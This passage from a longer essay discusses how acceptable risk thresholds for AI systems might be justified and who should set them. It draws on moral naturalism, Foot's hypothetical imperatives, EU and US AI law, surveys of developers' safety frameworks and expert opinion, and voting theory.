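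Evidence can also undermine an end that somebody holds because of a factual mistake. For example, someone might give disasters extra weight to cover indirect deaths, not knowing that analysts have already counted those deaths. Perhaps many of our ends depend on such mistakes, and people who knew everything relevant would agree about far more than we do. Some philosophers have made this idea part of a theory of what morality is.

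### If moral facts are natural facts

Moral naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts, of the same general kind as facts about health or the economy. It is a stronger claim than Laudan's normative naturalism, which concerns how rules depend on ends. If moral naturalism is true, investigators may be able to find out whether a risk is unacceptable, and evidence could select an end as well as rule some out.

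Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" defends a version of moral naturalism. He begins with what is good for one person, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. If he fully understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie depends on what this fully informed Lonnie would want for him, which is a fact about Lonnie's body and psychology that he can be wrong about.

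Railton then extends the idea to morality. Roughly, an arrangement is right if people with full and vivid information would rationally approve of it when counting the interests of everyone affected equally. He also thinks societies get some feedback about whether their arrangements are right. When a society neglects the interests of a large group, the group's members become discontented and may protest or rebel, which can push the society towards arrangements that take better account of them.

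On Railton's view, the right safety threshold would be the one that people would approve under these conditions. A survey of actual opinion would be only weak evidence, because the respondents may misunderstand the risk. The theory would easily rule out some ends, such as a developer's wish to beat its rival whatever happens to everyone else. But counting interests equally does not obviously determine how to combine them. If the medicines reach only rich countries, a fully informed person who counts interests equally could add up the gains and losses and approve the release. Another could insist that the people who bear the risk must also benefit. Railton's theory would need more detail to settle which of them is right, and people would dispute that detail as much as the threshold.

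Richard Boyd's 1988 paper "How to Be a Moral Realist" compares goodness to biological kinds such as species. Members of a species share many features, which natural mechanisms keep together, but biologists have no exact list of features that every member must have. Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These tend to support one another, and attitudes such as mutual respect and institutions such as democracy help keep them together. People learn about the cluster by adjusting their moral beliefs, theories and observations to each other. This process somewhat resembles Laudan's net, with moral ends included.

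An investigator who accepted Boyd's view would ask how a release affects the whole cluster. New medicines would improve people's health, but a constant fear of attack might damage their trust in each other. Boyd also expects the boundaries of the cluster to be vague. It might be a fact that a 1 in 10 annual chance of killing a million people is too high, while no fact determines whether the limit should be 1 in 100,000 or 2 in 100,000. If so, even a complete moral science would not fully determine the limit.

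### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the most famous argument against views that identify goodness with a natural property, such as being what informed people would approve. Even if we know that informed people would approve of something, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas we can't sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness can't be the same thing as any natural property. He called identifying the two the naturalistic fallacy, a name that people now also use for the step from "is" to "ought".

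Boyd and other naturalists reply that people can discover an identity that isn't obvious from the meanings of the words. Before anyone knew what water was made of, a person who understood the word "water" could wonder whether it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open to her even though water was already H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, the question of whether an approved risk is really acceptable may be open only because we haven't yet learned what acceptability is.

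This reply seems to me to defeat Moore's argument as a proof that moral naturalism is false, but it does not show that naturalism is true. The comparison with water also shows that moral enquiry lacks agreed experiments. Chemists could point to samples that everybody called water, and they came to agree about which experiments would reveal its composition. The two managers agree about some clear cases, such as a release that kills thousands of people for no benefit, but they have no experiment whose result they would both accept as showing that a death in a disaster counts ten times as much as another death.

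Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further difficulty in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet much like ours where people also use the word "good" to guide their choices, but a different natural property regulates how they use it. Our use might follow the consequences of actions, for example, while theirs follows certain duties. Most of us would say that we disagree with them about what is good, but if "good" worked like "water", we would only be talking about different things. Similarly, the two managers don't think they mean different things by "acceptable" when one calls a risk acceptable and the other denies it. A naturalist can answer that both uses follow the same property imperfectly, but must then explain how to find out which follows it more closely.

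Railton's feedback from discontent may provide some evidence that an end is mistaken, but it is weakest for the rare and enormous harms that safety thresholds are supposed to prevent. If a company exposed 7 billion people to a risk, gave them nothing in return, and mass protests followed, the protests would be some evidence that the company had neglected their interests. But people don't protest against a danger they have never heard of, and they may protest against a harmless product because of a rumour. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to be discontented, and the people whom extinction prevented from being born couldn't protest either.

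If moral naturalism is true, evidence could in principle settle disputes about ends, and it would be a mistake to treat them as matters of taste. But a regulator who has to set a threshold this year can't use moral science to decide how much weight to give a disaster, because its supporters have not agreed on a test that would measure that weight.

### Foot's volunteers

Even if somebody found such a test, and it showed that a limit of 2 in 100,000 is morally right, a company that cares only about its profits might have no reason to respect the limit. Foot argued this in a 1972 paper, "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives". Moral rules apply to people whatever they want, but so do the rules of etiquette, and hardly anyone thinks that etiquette gives people a reason to act if they have no interest in it. Foot saw no proof that morality is different. She thought we could call a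 person who rejects morality wicked, but could not show that he is irrational or inconsistent.

Many readers found this alarming because it seemed to make moral duties optional. Foot replied that people who care about justice and about each other don't need a categorical command to make them act. She compared them to volunteers in an army that fights for liberty, who can be as committed as conscripts. She later gave up this view and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that acting well is part of reasoning well as a human being. Railton's naturalism does not require her later position. He accepts that people may know what is morally right and still lack a reason to do it, if it is unconnected to anything they want.

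In Foot's 1972 view, morality is much like science as Laudan describes it. A moral threshold becomes advice to people who have a certain end: "If you care about the people whom this system might kill, do not add more than this much risk." Evidence can bear on whether the limit protects those people, but it can't make anyone care about them. Most large AI developers say that they do care. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. Critics of such a developer can use evidence to argue that its threshold fails to serve its stated end, without having to prove that morality binds everyone. The same evidence would be no use against a company that openly cared only about profit until somebody made the release unprofitable, for example with a large enough fine.

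## Who should set the threshold when the ends stay contested?

A government has to set a risk limit before it can fine companies for exceeding it. People who disagree about what the limit should protect will also disagree about where to set it, but they will all have to live with the result. If no evidence can show who is right, they may look instead for a fair way to decide.

A candidate who loses an election usually thinks the voters made a mistake, but she accepts the result because she accepts the procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures whose results can be judged by a separate standard from those where no such standard exists. A criminal trial is supposed to convict the people who committed the crime, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. But if people freely make a series of fair bets, the only correct distribution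 of the winnings is the one the bets produce.

Setting a threshold involves both factual questions and value judgments. A committee that badly underestimates how many groups want to build a biological weapon has made a mistake, however fairly it treated everyone. But when it decides whether a death in a disaster counts three times or five times as much as another death, it has no agreed answer to check its decision against. A fair procedure may then be the best reason it can offer the people who wanted a different weight.

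### What the law leaves open

Legislators have so far mostly avoided choosing a limit. *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, covers high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications. A company that provides such a system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify that level of risk or who judges it, though the company will normally judge first because it runs the risk assessment. The company must also reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, and test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, but again the article gives no figure. An amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

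*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" partly through a principle that British nuclear operators follow, which is to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company that followed this principle would still have to decide how much money or medical research is too much to give up to save one life.

The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. A developer can show that it follows them by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must "describe and justify" how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. They may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives each developer's full framework and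 can assess whether the criteria are appropriate, but the Code contains no maximum probability of harm to compare them with.

Signatories also have to report whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A developer that consults no government can comply by saying so. The gap is unlikely to be an oversight, because two vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the text, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, have both written about how hard it is to choose acceptance criteria.

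In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt it for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They quote NIST's recommendation that when risks are unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. NIST's examples of unacceptable risk include the presence of "catastrophic risks", but NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance. Koessler and colleagues find little guidance in the framework on how to do that.

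Two American states have put numbers into law, and no fact about AI explains why their legislatures started with different ones. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the figure at 100 or more people. They later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

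These figures specify how bad a harm must be, but not how probable, beyond requiring the risk to be "material". Two people could agree that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people and disagree about whether that risk is material.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. This may discourage developers from setting exact limits, because a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 gives a court much more to check than a promise to keep it "acceptable."

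### How developers choose for themselves

Because the law leaves so much to developers, how they decide matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

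Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None documented how it set its tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. Several companies described the harms they wanted to prevent, and xAI quantified one kind as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept.

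Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company that consulted outsiders without writing it down would still get zero. They adapted their criteria from a proposal one of them had helped write, and they acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. A low score shows that outsiders can't tell from the framework which ends the company had in mind or whose interests it considered, but it doesn't show that the company chose a bad limit.

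The Future of Life Institute's comparison of policies from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons capabilities, and it shared its list of concerning capabilities only with selected organisations. xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the institute found nothing connecting this figure to a particular route to harm. Without such a connection, nobody can work out whether the limit is strict enough.

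### Regulators or developers?

We can use the simple rule from earlier to examine Koessler and colleagues' argument for regulators, that much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. Suppose society as a whole should accept a release when its risk is below p*, the benefits divided by the harm. If the company receives a share b of the benefits and bears a share h of the harm, then a company that considers only its own gains and losses will use the threshold

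p<sub>company</sub> = (b/h) × p*.

A company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion and a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, its share of the harm, h, is at most 5%. If it also collects 20% of the benefits, its threshold is at least four times as high as society's.

Under the same formula, a company can also be too cautious. If it collects only 1% of the benefits, perhaps because they are scientific discoveries anyone can use, its threshold is a fifth of society's. The argument for regulators is therefore strongest for the largest disasters, where h is tiny, and for products that earn a lot of money.

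One reason to leave the decision to developers is that they know more. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take responsibility for managing risks when it has much better information than others, and a developer knows best what its models can do and how customers use them. Developers can also act faster. Anthropic revised its thresholds three times between February and July 2026, whereas a regulator might need years to change a rule and could lock in a limit that no longer makes sense. Regulators also have their own interests, since newspapers will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent, but hardly anyone will blame them for deaths from a disease that a delayed system might have helped cure.

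The argument that developers should set the threshold because they know the most is weaker than it looks. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have information companies lack, such as intelligence about how many people want to carry out attacks and how capable they are. More importantly, what governments and companies know are facts, and these don't determine how much risk is acceptable. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone how often a filter fails, but that doesn't make them better judges of how many failures other people should have to live with. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them do the measuring, provided somebody checks their measurements.

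Checking would be hard because a company that wants to release a system has an incentive to estimate its risk as low, and a fixed limit strengthens that incentive. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could make their own estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and ask a different one about each step of an attack. Using separate assessors would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall risk estimate. They also describe a more modest role for regulators, in which a company that exceeds its own threshold must notify the regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

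Regulators and developers aren't the only candidates:

| Who decides | Relevant knowledge | Interests that could distort the choice | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own systems and customers | Profit, and fear of falling behind rivals | Owners, customers and courts |
| Regulators | Threats and weak points in public defences | Fear of blame, or closeness to the industry | Ministers, legislators and courts |
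| Legislatures | Competing demands of different groups | Elections, donors and lobbyists | Voters in one country |
| Expert panels | Technical evidence | Funding and professional loyalties | Whoever appoints them |
| Randomly chosen citizens | Ordinary people's concerns, plus whatever they learn from briefings | Few of their own, though the organisers choose the briefings | Hardly anybody |

An expert panel looks best if we care most about technical knowledge, and it is well suited to estimating a risk. But toxicologists and computer scientists have no special training in weighing deaths against medicines, and if they choose the limit, the public can't vote them out. Legislators can lose their seats, so they have a better claim to make that choice, even though they need others to explain the evidence and fill in the details. (Levy and Perl's two-stage certification divides the work similarly.)

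Accountability to one country's voters is still poorly suited to a disaster that could kill people in every country, since people in Lagos, for example, can't vote out legislators in Sacramento.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds. The survey ran in September and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part, though fewer than 130 answered this question. They rated each option from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

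| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement about leaving thresholds to companies alone got the lowest rating of the survey's 98 statements. The experts also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, which supports the objection to company control. But they didn't want governments to decide alone either.

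Their preference for mixed panels carries less weight because the invitations went to AI researchers and members of an expert network, the people most likely to sit on such panels. Asked whose views should inform thresholds, respondents rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the general public lowest (0.66). About a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector worked in universities. Some participants were cautious about involving the public because people without technical knowledge may struggle to contribute.

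The experts agreed much less about how to justify a risk threshold. They mildly favoured using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). A panel of these experts would therefore probably disagree about its method from the start, and listing who belongs on the panel doesn't settle how its members should decide when they disagree.

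### Putting the limit to a vote

People who disagree about the threshold could vote on it. Suppose three groups, each with 100 people, have to choose a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. Group A wants 1 in 10,000, group B wants 1 in 100,000 and group C wants 1 in a million. Everybody prefers the middle limit to the one furthest from their own.

If the choice is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, groups B and C vote for the stricter limit and win by 200 to 100. If it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, groups A and B vote for the looser one and win by the same margin, so the middle limit beats both of the others. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when people's preferences line up along a single scale in this way, no majority will replace the choice of the median voter, the person in the middle.

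The median is also hard to manipulate. If group A pretends to want a limit of 1 in 100, the median is still 1 in 100,000. If the groups used the average instead, the same exaggeration would move the limit from about 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 300.

But the result depends on who votes. The company might argue that only its customers should decide, since they use the system. If its customers are 100 people from group A, 40 from group B and 20 from group C, a limit of 1 in 10,000 wins. Suppose instead that everybody from the three groups can vote, along with 200 people abroad who would be in danger from a disaster but wouldn't get the new medicines. If all 200 want a limit of 1 in a million, that limit wins with 300 votes out of 500. Each of the three limits wins under one of these electorates, even though everyone's preferences stay the same.

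The groups can't vote on who may vote, because they would first have to know who may take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A natural answer is to include everyone the decision could affect. If the decision could cause a global disaster, that means everyone alive as well as future generations, who can't vote.

Another difficulty appears when people vote on who gets the benefits as well as on the limit. Suppose the company can supply 90 million courses of treatment, and the groups have three plans to choose from:

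| Plan | Limit | Treatments for A | Treatments for B | Treatments for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 million | 30 million | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 60 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 30 million | 0 | 60 million |

If each group cares more about treatments than about the limit, groups B and C prefer plan 2 to plan 1, and groups A and C prefer plan 3 to plan 2. But groups A and B prefer plan 1 to plan 3, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

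In this situation, whoever decides the order of the votes decides the limit. If the groups vote first between plans 1 and 2 and then put the winner against plan 3, plan 3 wins. If they start with plans 2 and 3, plan 1 wins, and if they start with plans 1 and 3, plan 2 wins. A chairwoman can therefore get the limit she wants by keeping her favourite plan out of the first vote.

The groups could avoid the cycle by voting on the limit by itself and dividing the treatments later. The median voter would then choose 1 in 100,000, as before. But Hansson holds that people should bear a risk only as part of a system that also benefits them. Anyone who agrees will object to separating the two questions, because they can't say what risk is acceptable for group C until they know what group C will get.

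### Choosing a way to choose

A majority vote isn't neutral between the groups' values. It treats every voter equally and lets 200 people impose a risk on 100 who object. If the groups require unanimity instead, the limit depends on which decision needs everyone's agreement. If everyone must agree before a company may impose a risk, the limit is 1 in a million, because group C will refuse anything higher. If everyone must agree before the government may restrict a company, the limit is 1 in 10,000, because group A will refuse anything stricter. The two rules start from opposite views about whether people have a right to be safe or companies have a right to release their systems.

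The groups can work this out too, so group C will support the first unanimity rule, group A the second and group B the majority vote, and they will still disagree. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1980 that when people can predict what an institution will decide, they carry their disagreements over into the choice of institution. If the groups vote on the voting rule, they need another rule for that vote. Laudan stopped a similar regress in rules of method by appealing to learning from experience, a principle he thought everybody already accepted. No rule for making collective decisions is as uncontroversial, so the groups can't stop their regress the same way.

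Even so, people who disagree about ends manage to set up institutions together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered an explanation in a 1995 article: people often reach what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans owe it to nature, and others because a rare plant might contain a useful drug. They can pass a law together without settling which reason is better or giving up their deepest beliefs.

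The three groups could agree on a limit of 1 in 100,000 for different reasons. One person might support it because it is close to what her own cost-benefit analysis recommends, another because it is stricter than the limits companies now set for themselves, and a third because he is tired of arguing and wants a rule that everyone can plan around. This agreement goes further than the earlier cases in which a safeguard made a release acceptable to both managers, because some of these people would still prefer a different limit.

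They could also accept the same procedure for different reasons. This is easier when the procedure will cover many decisions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people who don't know which side they will be on in future disputes have a reason to choose rules that are fair to every side. Group A may expect to lose the first vote but win others, and it may prefer a fixed limit it dislikes to one that changes with every release.

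Sunstein recognised that people sometimes agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about particular cases. The word "acceptable" in the EU AI Act seems to be an example. Legislators with very different views about risk could all vote for it, but they left the companies and officials who have to apply it to resolve their disagreement. Agreeing on a number for a safety threshold is more useful than agreeing on a word like this.

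An agreement on a number is still fragile in the same ways as the managers' agreement to release a system with safeguards. Its supporters may split when the benefits change, and people who object to any risk imposed without consent won't join. The agreement also gives groups that weren't invited no reason to respect it.

### What evidence about procedures can add

Evidence is still useful despite the regress, because people choose procedures partly for their effects. "If you want honest risk estimates, have outside assessors make them" is a hypothetical imperative that researchers could test. They could have a company's own staff and outsiders each estimate the same system's risks, then compare both sets of estimates with the incidents later recorded, at least for harms frequent enough to be counted.

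They can also study deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss them with each other and with experts, and answer the survey again. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that after such discussions, people's preferences came closer to lining up along a single scale, especially on subjects that had received little public attention. That makes voting cycles less likely, so the three groups have a good reason to talk before they vote if they want a stable result. But it doesn't show that the limit they choose would be the right one, or that the organisers invited the right people.

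A procedure can also seem fairer than it is. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which students had to meet a work target set by an experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter announced the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the target, and some not at all. The first group rated the procedure as the fairest, but the second group still rated it as fairer than the third group did.

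This suggests that a regulator who wants people to accept a limit should listen to them, but it is equally useful to a company that wants to hold a public consultation and ignore the answers. Criticising that company requires the premise that people at risk should have a real influence on the limit, which the students' ratings can't establish.
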